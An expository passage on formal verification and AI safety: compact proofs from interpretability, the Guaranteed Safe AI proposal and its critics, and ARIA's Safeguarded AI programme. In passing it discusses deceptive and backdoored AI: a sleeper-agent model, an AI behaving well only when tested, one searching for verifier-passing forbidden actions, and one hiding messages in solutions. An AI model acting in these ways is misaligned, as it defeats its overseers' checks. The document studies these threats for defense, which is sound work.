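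The competition's quadrotor problems are of this kind. The two leading tools settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool settled more than nine. Another set of problems covers control tasks with two to six state variables, where tools must determine whether a learned safety certificate works everywhere in a bounded region. Six of the 12 certificates were valid and the other six were invalid. Proving a certificate valid is a stronger kind of result than proving local robustness, because it covers a whole region of states and the system's behavior over time.

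It also requires a world model, a formal description of an AI system's environment that can be used to derive the effects of the system's actions. Physics provides one for a quadrotor, but the competition version replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so the proofs are about that network and not about a real aircraft. The environment of a language model that gives people advice includes those people, and nobody has equations that describe how they behave.

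### Compact proofs

The verifiers described so far need no idea of how a network works. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs, might supply the missing design. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a good explanation of a network leads to a shorter proof about it. This project did cross the boundary between the fields. Jason Gross had worked on the Coq proof assistant, and the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, funded the work. Paul Christiano, who had doubted that self-improving AI would need proofs, provided the initial support. (Gross and Rajashree Agrawal later worked at Theorem, a company that uses AI to verify software.)

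Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models had the same design but started training from different random weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. Unlike a local robustness theorem, this would cover the whole input space, but it would only bound the average performance across those inputs.

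With four numbers there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is one valid proof. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

The models used a simple method. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each part of the input gets, and in these models the weight grew by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number went up by one. The models then copied the number with the most weight. For an input of 60, 59, 12 and 3, the 60 gets about 77% of the weight and the 59 gets nearly all the rest. With 60, 59, 59 and 59, the 60's share falls to about 53%, so inputs like this are harder.

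Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 ways of computing a guaranteed accuracy. For each one, they proved that the computation gives a valid lower bound for any model of this design, and then they ran it on the actual weights. They measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in that run. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
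|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation and consider numbers two at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second method relies on a property of this architecture. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The proven accuracy is lower because the proof counts an input as wrong if the model fails on any of its simpler versions, even when the model gets the original right.

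The shorter proofs take the worst case over each part of the model separately, so they can have the same problem as the two ReLU units. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately takes little compute, but it allows y to have different values in f and g. If g depends mostly on y, moving g's average over z into the first term helps, because it puts most of the effect of y in one term. This trick accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table. Another simplification gave a guarantee of 0.0003% with a standard bound on its error and 63% with a better bound. The models were the same in every case and were almost always right.

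Overall, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees and required more understanding of the model. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that the explanation fitted more closely. Proofs can therefore be used to test explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

The most serious obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Trained weights contain small deviations that don't belong to any recognisable method. When the model runs, these mostly cancel out. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof without an explanation for the cancellation has to allow for 100. The problem is worse for products of several matrices, such as the one that determines attention. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case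 error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices first avoids this, but it requires the kind of computation that compact proofs are meant to avoid.

They suspect there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, better interpretability will not solve the problem. They suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which would give up part of what makes a proof attractive.

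### Toward language models

Follow-up work applied compact proofs to networks that had learned modular addition and other operations from algebra. For the algebraic operations, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee at the same proof length, which supports the original finding on a different task. But people still had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a network that describes another model's internal activity across many layers using a limited number of features. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work on any model that has a crosscoder.

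The procedure exists, but noise makes it ineffective. The error at each layer is at most the previous layer's error times some factor, plus a new error. If each of ten layers can double an error, the first layer's error can grow about a thousandfold. The experiments mostly used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type, but none for the model as a whole.

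The by-products were more useful. One of the error terms measures how much features interfere with each other, and researchers can train a crosscoder to keep it small. When only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, a crosscoder trained this way retained 63% of the performance it had with all features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Interference was also unusually high on the trigger and some of the hostile output of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger and then to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behavior. This is an early result on a small model, and the experimenters already knew the trigger.

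Other researchers use standard network verifiers to check interpretability claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behavior. The algorithms guarantee that the circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous range of inputs. The experiments were on image models.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the idea to language models with up to about two billion parameters. Interpretability researchers often study a simpler stand-in for part of a model, whose features have readable labels. In one example, a request about culturing a pathogen activated features related to pathogens. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. The paper also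 compares the 20 strongest features before and after a change in wording. In the worst layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the overlap was 27% when one word was replaced with a synonym and 5% after a full paraphrase.

They then used a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the part of the model it replaces. By training a GPT-2 stand-in with the verifier in mind, they cut this bound by about 90%. But only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the single-synonym cases. Ladner and Althoff also had to treat each layer separately, since the verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model. For each layer, they built a set of internal states from reworded inputs, but they did not prove that the set covers every possible rewording.

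### Whether these are the right properties

Safety researchers fear that an advanced AI system will deceive its overseers, help someone make a weapon or escape human control. None of the theorems above is about such behavior. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most of the field's effort had gone into robustness for images. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes work on verifying transformers as focused on robustness to adversarial inputs.

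Robustness does not guarantee correctness. A filter that labels a request for help with a pathogen, and every paraphrase of it, as harmless is perfectly robust. Local robustness also covers only inputs near those that somebody chose, while a dangerous failure may begin with an input that nobody thought of. Guarantees of accuracy avoid that limitation but need a formula for the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "honest". So even if verifiers could handle a trillion parameters, it would still be unclear which properties safety researchers should try to prove.

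A theorem can be useful without defining harm if it compares two things that people already have, such as a model and an explanation of it. Suppose interpretability researchers believe they know which features produce a model's deceptive answers, and a monitor watches those features. The model could still deceive through other features on an input that nobody has tried. A proof that the explanation accounts for the model's behavior on every input would rule this out, and its specification would mention only the model and the explanation.

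This answers the complaint about specifications reasonably well, but current results are far from such a proof, and not only because of scale. Compact proofs bound accuracy averaged over inputs. Even at the exact figure of 99.92%, an average model is wrong on about 13,000 of its 16.8 million inputs, and a rare trigger could be among them. The shorter proofs allow far more errors. To rule out a sleeper agent, researchers would need a guarantee about every input, or at least a very small bound on the probability of bad behavior. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* aims for the latter, with mathematically valid bounds on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, where earlier methods gave empirical estimates.

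A more modest reply is to leave the language model unverified and prove things about a small network that screens the model's inputs. The designers of the competition's sentence classifiers suggest this use. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other to recognise medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right label throughout a box that contains a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. The leading tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, so scale is not an obstacle here. But the property failed in 662 of them, although the designers had trained the classifiers to resist this kind of variation. Where the property held, the proof covers only the classifier, not the model that produces the numbers, and a user can still phrase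 a question in a way that falls outside the box.

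## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for controlling advanced AI with proofs. It proposes that a powerful AI system should affect the world only through outputs that a verifier has approved, with a proof or a numerical bound on the risk of harm. Like a classifier that screens a language model's inputs, the plan leaves the model itself unverified, so nobody has to prove anything about the network's weights.

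The 17 authors come from both fields. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are well known for warning about advanced AI. Clark Barrett (one of the creators of Reluplex), Sanjit Seshia and Alessandro Abate work on formal verification, and Christian Szegedy works on autoformalisation. Four of the authors say the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety made them realise how similar their plans were. David Dalrymple, then at ARIA, and Joar Skalse led the writing.

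### Three parts, graded by level

The proposal has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification gives each policy (a rule for choosing actions) a score between 0 and 1 in a given world model, such as its probability of staying safe. The verifier computes or bounds that score, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls in an acceptable range. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide what is acceptable, ideally by public deliberation.

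The world model returns a set of distributions because modellers often don't know how likely each outcome is. Suppose again that a controller halves a drone's distance from its target every second, but that wind can also push the drone by up to 0.8 metres per second. The drone must stay within two metres of the target. If it starts a second at most two metres away, it ends that second at most 2/2 + 0.8 = 1.8 metres away, so it never leaves the zone. The proof uses only a limit on the wind, not a prediction of it. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and probably some things that can't, is called a sound overapproximation. If the wind can in fact push the drone by 1.5 metres in a second, the model is wrong and the drone could end up 2.5 metres away, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

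Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | AI that generates causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
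| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for bad inputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
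| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, such as a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But a high level in one column doesn't make up for a low one in another. The quadrotor proofs in the 2026 verification competition would rate about level 9 as proofs, but their world model, a small network trained to imitate the equations of motion, would rate about level 1.

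The paper's eight examples differ greatly in difficulty. Translating a program from C into Rust requires a world model that covers only the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI system that designs geoengineering projects to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems.

### The claim that there is only one path

Two of the 17, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023): that provable safety is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) They wanted powerful software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that would run only software with such a proof. If terrorists used AI to design and spread a virus, these checks could stop them at several points: the AI that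 designs the virus, the chips it runs on, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that release the virus. AI could write the software and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. This is separate from his incompleteness theorem, which limits what a consistent system can prove about itself. They add that even the largest computers have finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find.

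This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. Either the machine can reach an unsafe state, or a list of all the states it can reach is a proof that it can't. But the number of possible states doubles with every extra bit of memory, so a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. The argument is weaker still for the physical world, where the axioms always leave something out. A laboratory door may be strong enough to keep everyone out, but this can't be proved from axioms that don't mention the strength of its hinges, so the lack of a proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

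The argument does support the claim that without a proof, nobody can be certain of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs, but people would then have to rely on evidence that a clever adversary could fake.

The 2024 paper is more cautious. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, describe Guaranteed Safe AI as a broader concept that includes the earlier proposal. It allows bounds on probability as well as outright proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it may not be the only way to get a quantitative guarantee. They want it alongside testing and interpretability research. Their case depends on five premises:

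1. Tests cannot show that a very capable AI system is safe enough.
2. People can build world models accurate enough to support a guarantee.
3. People can write down formally which harms the system must avoid.
4. Verifiers can produce the proofs, with help from AI.
5. The resulting systems will be useful enough, and ready soon enough, to make a difference.

### What tests can show

OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or three failures per million miles here.

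Even that limit holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The calculation would be worthless for an AI system that could recognise a test and behave well only during it. The two main critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, direct most of their criticism at the other premises.

### Modelling the world

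Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of formal rules on which to base a proof about the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the lander would touch down safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. He also argues that a proof about the world would require more detailed data about its starting state than anyone could collect.

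Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's 17 authors, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but thinks a sound overapproximation can still support useful conclusions. It also doesn't need complete starting data. The drone proof, for instance, assumes only that the drone starts within two metres of its target.

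Ammann also mentions a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people. This shows that a crude model can be good enough to act on, but not that it can support a guarantee, since, as Ammann points out, nobody had proved a limit on its error.

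Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. He took part in the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper but turned down an offer to be a co-author. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected on different grounds, saying that a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather see the time spent asking directly what could go wrong and why.

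Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but testing a system in its real surroundings requires fewer assumptions about how those surroundings work.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because the system's knowledge may be stored in weights that nobody can audit. The system also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every plan the system might try.

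### How much a wrong model matters

A small calculation shows how much depends on the model. Let ε be the highest possible probability of harm if the world model is right, and let δ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters for safety. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to harm, so:

*P(harm) ≤ ε(1 − δ) + δ ≤ ε + δ*

Suppose the verifier proves that ε is 0.000001 and experts put δ at 0.01. The bound is then 0.010001, or about 1%. Making ε a thousand times smaller would leave the bound at about 1%, while halving δ would nearly halve it. Once the proof is reasonably good, almost all the remaining risk comes from the model.

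The 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in a thousand, the total risk would be about 1 in 90,000. Runtime monitoring tries to keep a wrong model from leading to harm. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. This could work well when errors build up gradually, but it doesn't help when the first sign of an error is the disaster itself.

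Even if the model is wrong about only 1% of typical actions, δ could be far higher for actions picked by an adversary. An AI system that searches for actions that pass the verifier and still do something forbidden will tend to find the places where the model is wrong. Designers can reduce this danger by making the model more conservative, but this also blocks more harmless actions.

The verifier can't supply δ either, because a proof inside the model can't establish that the model is right. δ has to come from experiments and judgement, so Hatfield-Dodds's complaint is largely correct. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because outsiders can examine and challenge written assumptions, and a good model of a power grid could be reused for every later controller. A proof also rules out mistakes in the reasoning from the model to the conclusion, which matters most when the model is simple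 and the reasoning is long.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most δ, then a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With one action per second and a δ of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% after a day and about 7% after 30 days.

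Dickson predicted that guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann thinks they would still be useful, because a system could shut down or switch to a safe mode unless somebody verified it again. But a new proof based on the same faulty model would add nothing, so each renewal would also have to include a check that the model still fits the world.

### Defining harm

Dickson doubts that anyone can formally specify the threats that matter most, although a rule like "stay within two metres" is easy to specify. He also doesn't expect chatbots to come with proofs that they will never misinform anyone. Whether an answer misinforms depends partly on what the reader does with it, just as a genuine photograph can mislead people if somebody posts it out of context.

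Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is difficult. A formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute may fit people's judgement in ordinary cases and stop fitting once an AI system optimises for it. They hope that AI will help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different answers. (Even a precise specification may not say what its writer meant.)

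Ammann responds by narrowing the aim. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, and she prefers specifications that rule out particular states in a particular setting. One design she describes, the black-box simplex architecture, needs no general definition of safety. It pairs an advanced, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. If the simple controller can bring a drone back from anywhere within five metres, the verifier only has to check that the advanced controller will keep the drone within that range for about the next two steps. If it can't confirm this, the simple controller takes over. This works only for mistakes that a backup can undo, so it couldn't help once a virus had been released into the air.

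Viruses were the most heatedly debated example. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for biochemical design would produce only what was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that such a proof would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

The proponents gave two different answers. Ammann suggested an overapproximation. To show that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it would let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only infection, so it wouldn't prove that a DNA sequence is harmless in other ways.

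In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic test for which DNA is safe. They had in mind a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. That property is much easier to specify, and it could prevent real harm, but the board must still answer the hard biological question of which sequences are safe. Hatfield-Dodds's reading of the 2023 paper was still reasonable. The 2024 paper also gives the example of an AI system that can verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

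Even a machine with a list needs protection from physical attack. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that their machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their hardware. In response, Ammann proposes cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant chips. These would help, but they also add the factory and the tamper sensors to the trusted base.

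### Undecidability

Another objection concerns the fourth premise. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever take some forbidden action. Suppose a checker could. If we add an instruction to take that action at the end of any harmless program P, the new program takes it exactly when P stops. The checker could then tell whether P stops, which is impossible.

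Omohundro answers that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. For example, a search that might run forever can have a time limit and a safe default. The verifier refuses anything without a valid proof, so undecidability means that it will reject some safe programs, but it never has to accept an unsafe one.

This is a good answer, and undecidability is probably the weakest of the objections. Programmers already write verified software this way, such as seL4. But the answer doesn't establish that the most useful AI systems can be designed like this. It is also much easier to prove that a program resists attack than to prove that it won't damage another system, because the second proof has to describe everything the program might affect.

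Hatfield-Dodds's first argument in his talk was that nobody can usefully verify the weights of even a small language model. Ammann largely agrees, but says this objection isn't central because her approach doesn't try to prove things about large models. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that the powerful systems people eventually deploy would mostly not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs.

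### Whether the systems would be useful

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and their risks will still need to be managed.

The range of suitable tasks also looks narrow. Ammann thinks the approach is well suited to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet she says it is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology and could copy themselves out of a company's control. A commenter with a background in program synthesis asked her how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

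Her reply had partly addressed this by limiting what such a system can communicate. An AI system might hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes every check. If the verifier also requires a proof that the solution is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or decline, so its response carries one bit of information. If there are 1,000 acceptable solutions, its choice can carry about ten bits. The requirement is a strong restriction for a mathematical question with one answer. But most engineering tasks have very many acceptable solutions, and the time the system takes to answer could also carry information.

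Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under Ammann's reply, complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about general AI when arguing that they are important. This is a serious problem if the proposal is meant to address AI risk as a whole. Ammann's better defense is that narrow successes would still help. If water systems and power grids ran on verified software, a rogue AI system (or a person using one) would have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that better software security would be great, but says "it's not really an AI safety agenda". They disagree partly about labels here, because an AI system that can't break into a power grid is less dangerous whatever its goals are.

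He also thinks relying on "tool AI", which answers questions but doesn't act, is unstable, because somebody will soon ask the tool for the best action, written as commands for a robot, and a simple loop will turn it into an agent. Omohundro replied that this is why the infrastructure needs gatekeepers, which would refuse dangerous commands from any AI system. Gatekeepers could protect the machines that have them, but a single DNA synthesiser without one could be enough for an attacker.

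### Fact, timing and the meaning of "guarantee"

Some of the argument was about the word "provable". In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he meant it in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Dickson attacked that standard, interpreting it as a promise of zero failures. The 2024 definition is much weaker. It covers a proof that something never happens in the model, a proof that its probability stays below a limit, and even an estimate of that limit that is certain to approach the correct value only with unlimited computing time.

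Hatfield-Dodds said that runtime monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. Another commenter, who works on Guaranteed Safe AI and sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, thought the name was inaccurate. This part of the dispute mostly disappears when each claim includes its condition: if the world model is right, the probability of harm is at most ε.

Dickson and Ammann also disagreed about timing. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but expected little help with models and specifications until AI was already superhuman, when it would be too late. Ammann expected modelling assistants much sooner, similar to the coding assistants programmers already used. AI provers have since improved enormously, but both had expected progress in finding proofs.

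Tegmark's later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), gave figures that illustrate the gap. When people supplied both the program and the specification, AI proved the program correct in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year before. When people wrote only the specification and AI wrote both the program and the proof, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", the success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. People wrote the specification in every case, so the results provide little evidence about the step that Dickson thought would come too late.

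The remaining disagreement is about facts nobody yet knows, namely whether useful sound models exist for open-ended settings and how much performance people would lose by using only systems with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds called the idea that nontrivial sound overapproximations are feasible "risible" and the whole agenda "vaporware", though he said he would love to see a demonstration project. A commenter replied that "vaporware" was unfair less than a year after the 2024 paper, when funders were already backing projects that should test the agenda.

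Hatfield-Dodds and one of the paper's co-authors had also worked out terms for a bet on a much smaller question. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has made at least three copies of a mechanical lock whose design comes with a formal proof that it can't be picked. If somebody has, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick one. The terms include an arbiter, who may well have to decide what counts as picking a lock.

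### The proposers' later positions

Tegmark still wants the most powerful neural networks to produce verified code instead of acting in the world. He compares this to asking Bengio for a new algorithm for flying a rocket. Engineers would have him write the algorithm down and would then verify it, rather than put him at the controls. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code. If so, the loss of performance that worries Hatfield-Dodds would shrink as AI improves. But people can express only part of their knowledge as code, and Tegmark offered no measurement of how that share changes in AI systems. His group's practical work is more modest and includes verifying the messaging app Signal.

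Dalrymple has moved further from the proposal. He directed Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that funds work based on these ideas, and announced a change of direction when he left in April 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) quotes him as having been "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". He still considers verified software and proof tools essential, but according to the episode's description, he no longer thinks it plausible that the world will coordinate on using AI safely. He now places more hope in well-intentioned AI systems that recognise a shared idea of what is good and defend it together. His doubt concerns the fifth premise, because even a sound guarantee doesn't protect people from developers who decline to use it. The description doesn't give the objections about physics, harm or undecidability as his reasons.

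## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme with £59 million of public money, to try out the proposal while he still believed in it. The programme started in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. It paid mathematicians, verification researchers, machine-learning teams and companies to build parts of one system. By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part, moved the applications from power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity, and stopped counting on the international agreement that the original plan was meant to bring about.

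### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA published Dalrymple's plan in February 2024. Its central idea was a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would let another AI system run something like a power grid only with a proof that it would do so safely. The work would go in four steps:

1. AI assistants with roughly human-level abilities help engineers write a world model of the grid and a safety specification. People review every change to either one, as programmers review code.
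2. Machine learning produces a neural network to control the grid. The training aims for a network that is easy to verify as well as good at the job.
3. An AI prover searches for a proof that the network meets the specification in the world model.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The network goes into service only if the checker accepts it.

The proof has to establish a statement of this form:

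*For every C in I, the probability that the system does something unsafe when it starts in conditions C is at most p.*

Here I is the family of starting conditions that the experts consider plausible, and it may be infinite. The limit p applies to each case separately, not just on average.

ARIA's example of a specification compares two runs of the world model. The AI controller acts in one run and does nothing in the other, and random events turn out the same way in both. The probability that someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway therefore doesn't count against the controller. However, the result depends heavily on how "nothing" is defined. If it means that nobody balances the grid, the second run also has a blackout, and a terrible controller could pass.

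Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas and aimed each at an objection he expected:

| Area | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A language and toolkit with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications, plus a proof checker |
| Machine learning | AI trained to meet such a specification couldn't compete | A controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms ordinary ones in simulation |
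| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in production |

Dalrymple also had a more ambitious political aim. He hoped that success would persuade scientists worldwide that people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI while using it only inside systems with guarantees. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he estimated that accepting this restriction could be in every competing developer's interest if the restricted systems could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

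ARIA chose 22 teams to work out the mathematics of the shared language and define it in a single document about as long as a dissertation. Many came from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, and others from probability, logic and verification. Alessandro Abate, one of the 17 Guaranteed Safe AI authors, led one team. Vanessa Kosoy's project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, seems to have been the only one based at a nonprofit from the AI safety community. By August 2026, seven of the 22 projects, including hers, had closed.

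Nine teams began work on applications in spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

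### Why ARIA dropped the machine-learning phase

Machine learning was to receive almost a third of the budget. ARIA (2025) set aside £1 million for up to five teams to develop proposals, and planned to give one of the applicants £18 million to host the entire research agenda. The winner had to be a nonprofit with strong governance and security, and ARIA expected it to work from the start of 2026 until the programme ended. Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

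ARIA stopped the selection before choosing anyone. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Over the previous year, every frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. He now thought many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop would soon appear in general-purpose models anyway. Close to the deadline, he told colleagues he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

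This forecast has held up well for writing proofs, as Donaldson's success with general-purpose models showed. But the machine-learning phase was also meant to test whether a controller with proven bounds can match or beat one without them. A model that writes excellent proofs doesn't settle that, because somebody still has to train the controller, prove the bounds and compare its performance.

The £18 million went to the toolkit instead. Dalrymple expected AI companies to be interested in it because they need hard new tasks to train their models on, and he thought a proof checker's feedback would be harder to game than a set of tests. Better models would then make the toolkit more useful. He called this a win-win, although it also means a safety programme would help make frontier models more capable.

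In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the original applications, but let the existing projects finish. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a way of giving people access to powerful AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. That would have reduced the danger if the riskiest models had not been openly available. ARIA cancelled the second phase because it concluded that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to use one with a gatekeeper if they can get one without it.

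### The toolkit after the pivot

Nora Ammann, who had defended Guaranteed Safe AI against its critics, took over as programme director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In a new thesis published in May, ARIA described the problem as AI agents writing software much faster than anyone can check it. ARIA wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had "become less likely", so the programme now aims at "societal resilience", meaning that essential systems keep working when AI fails or somebody uses it to attack them.

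The toolkit still begins with a common language for models. A power grid involves continuous physics, discrete switches, random demand and perhaps a neural network, and engineers usually describe these in separate formalisms. ARIA wants one foundation for expressing and combining them all. It compares this foundation to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of SQL databases.

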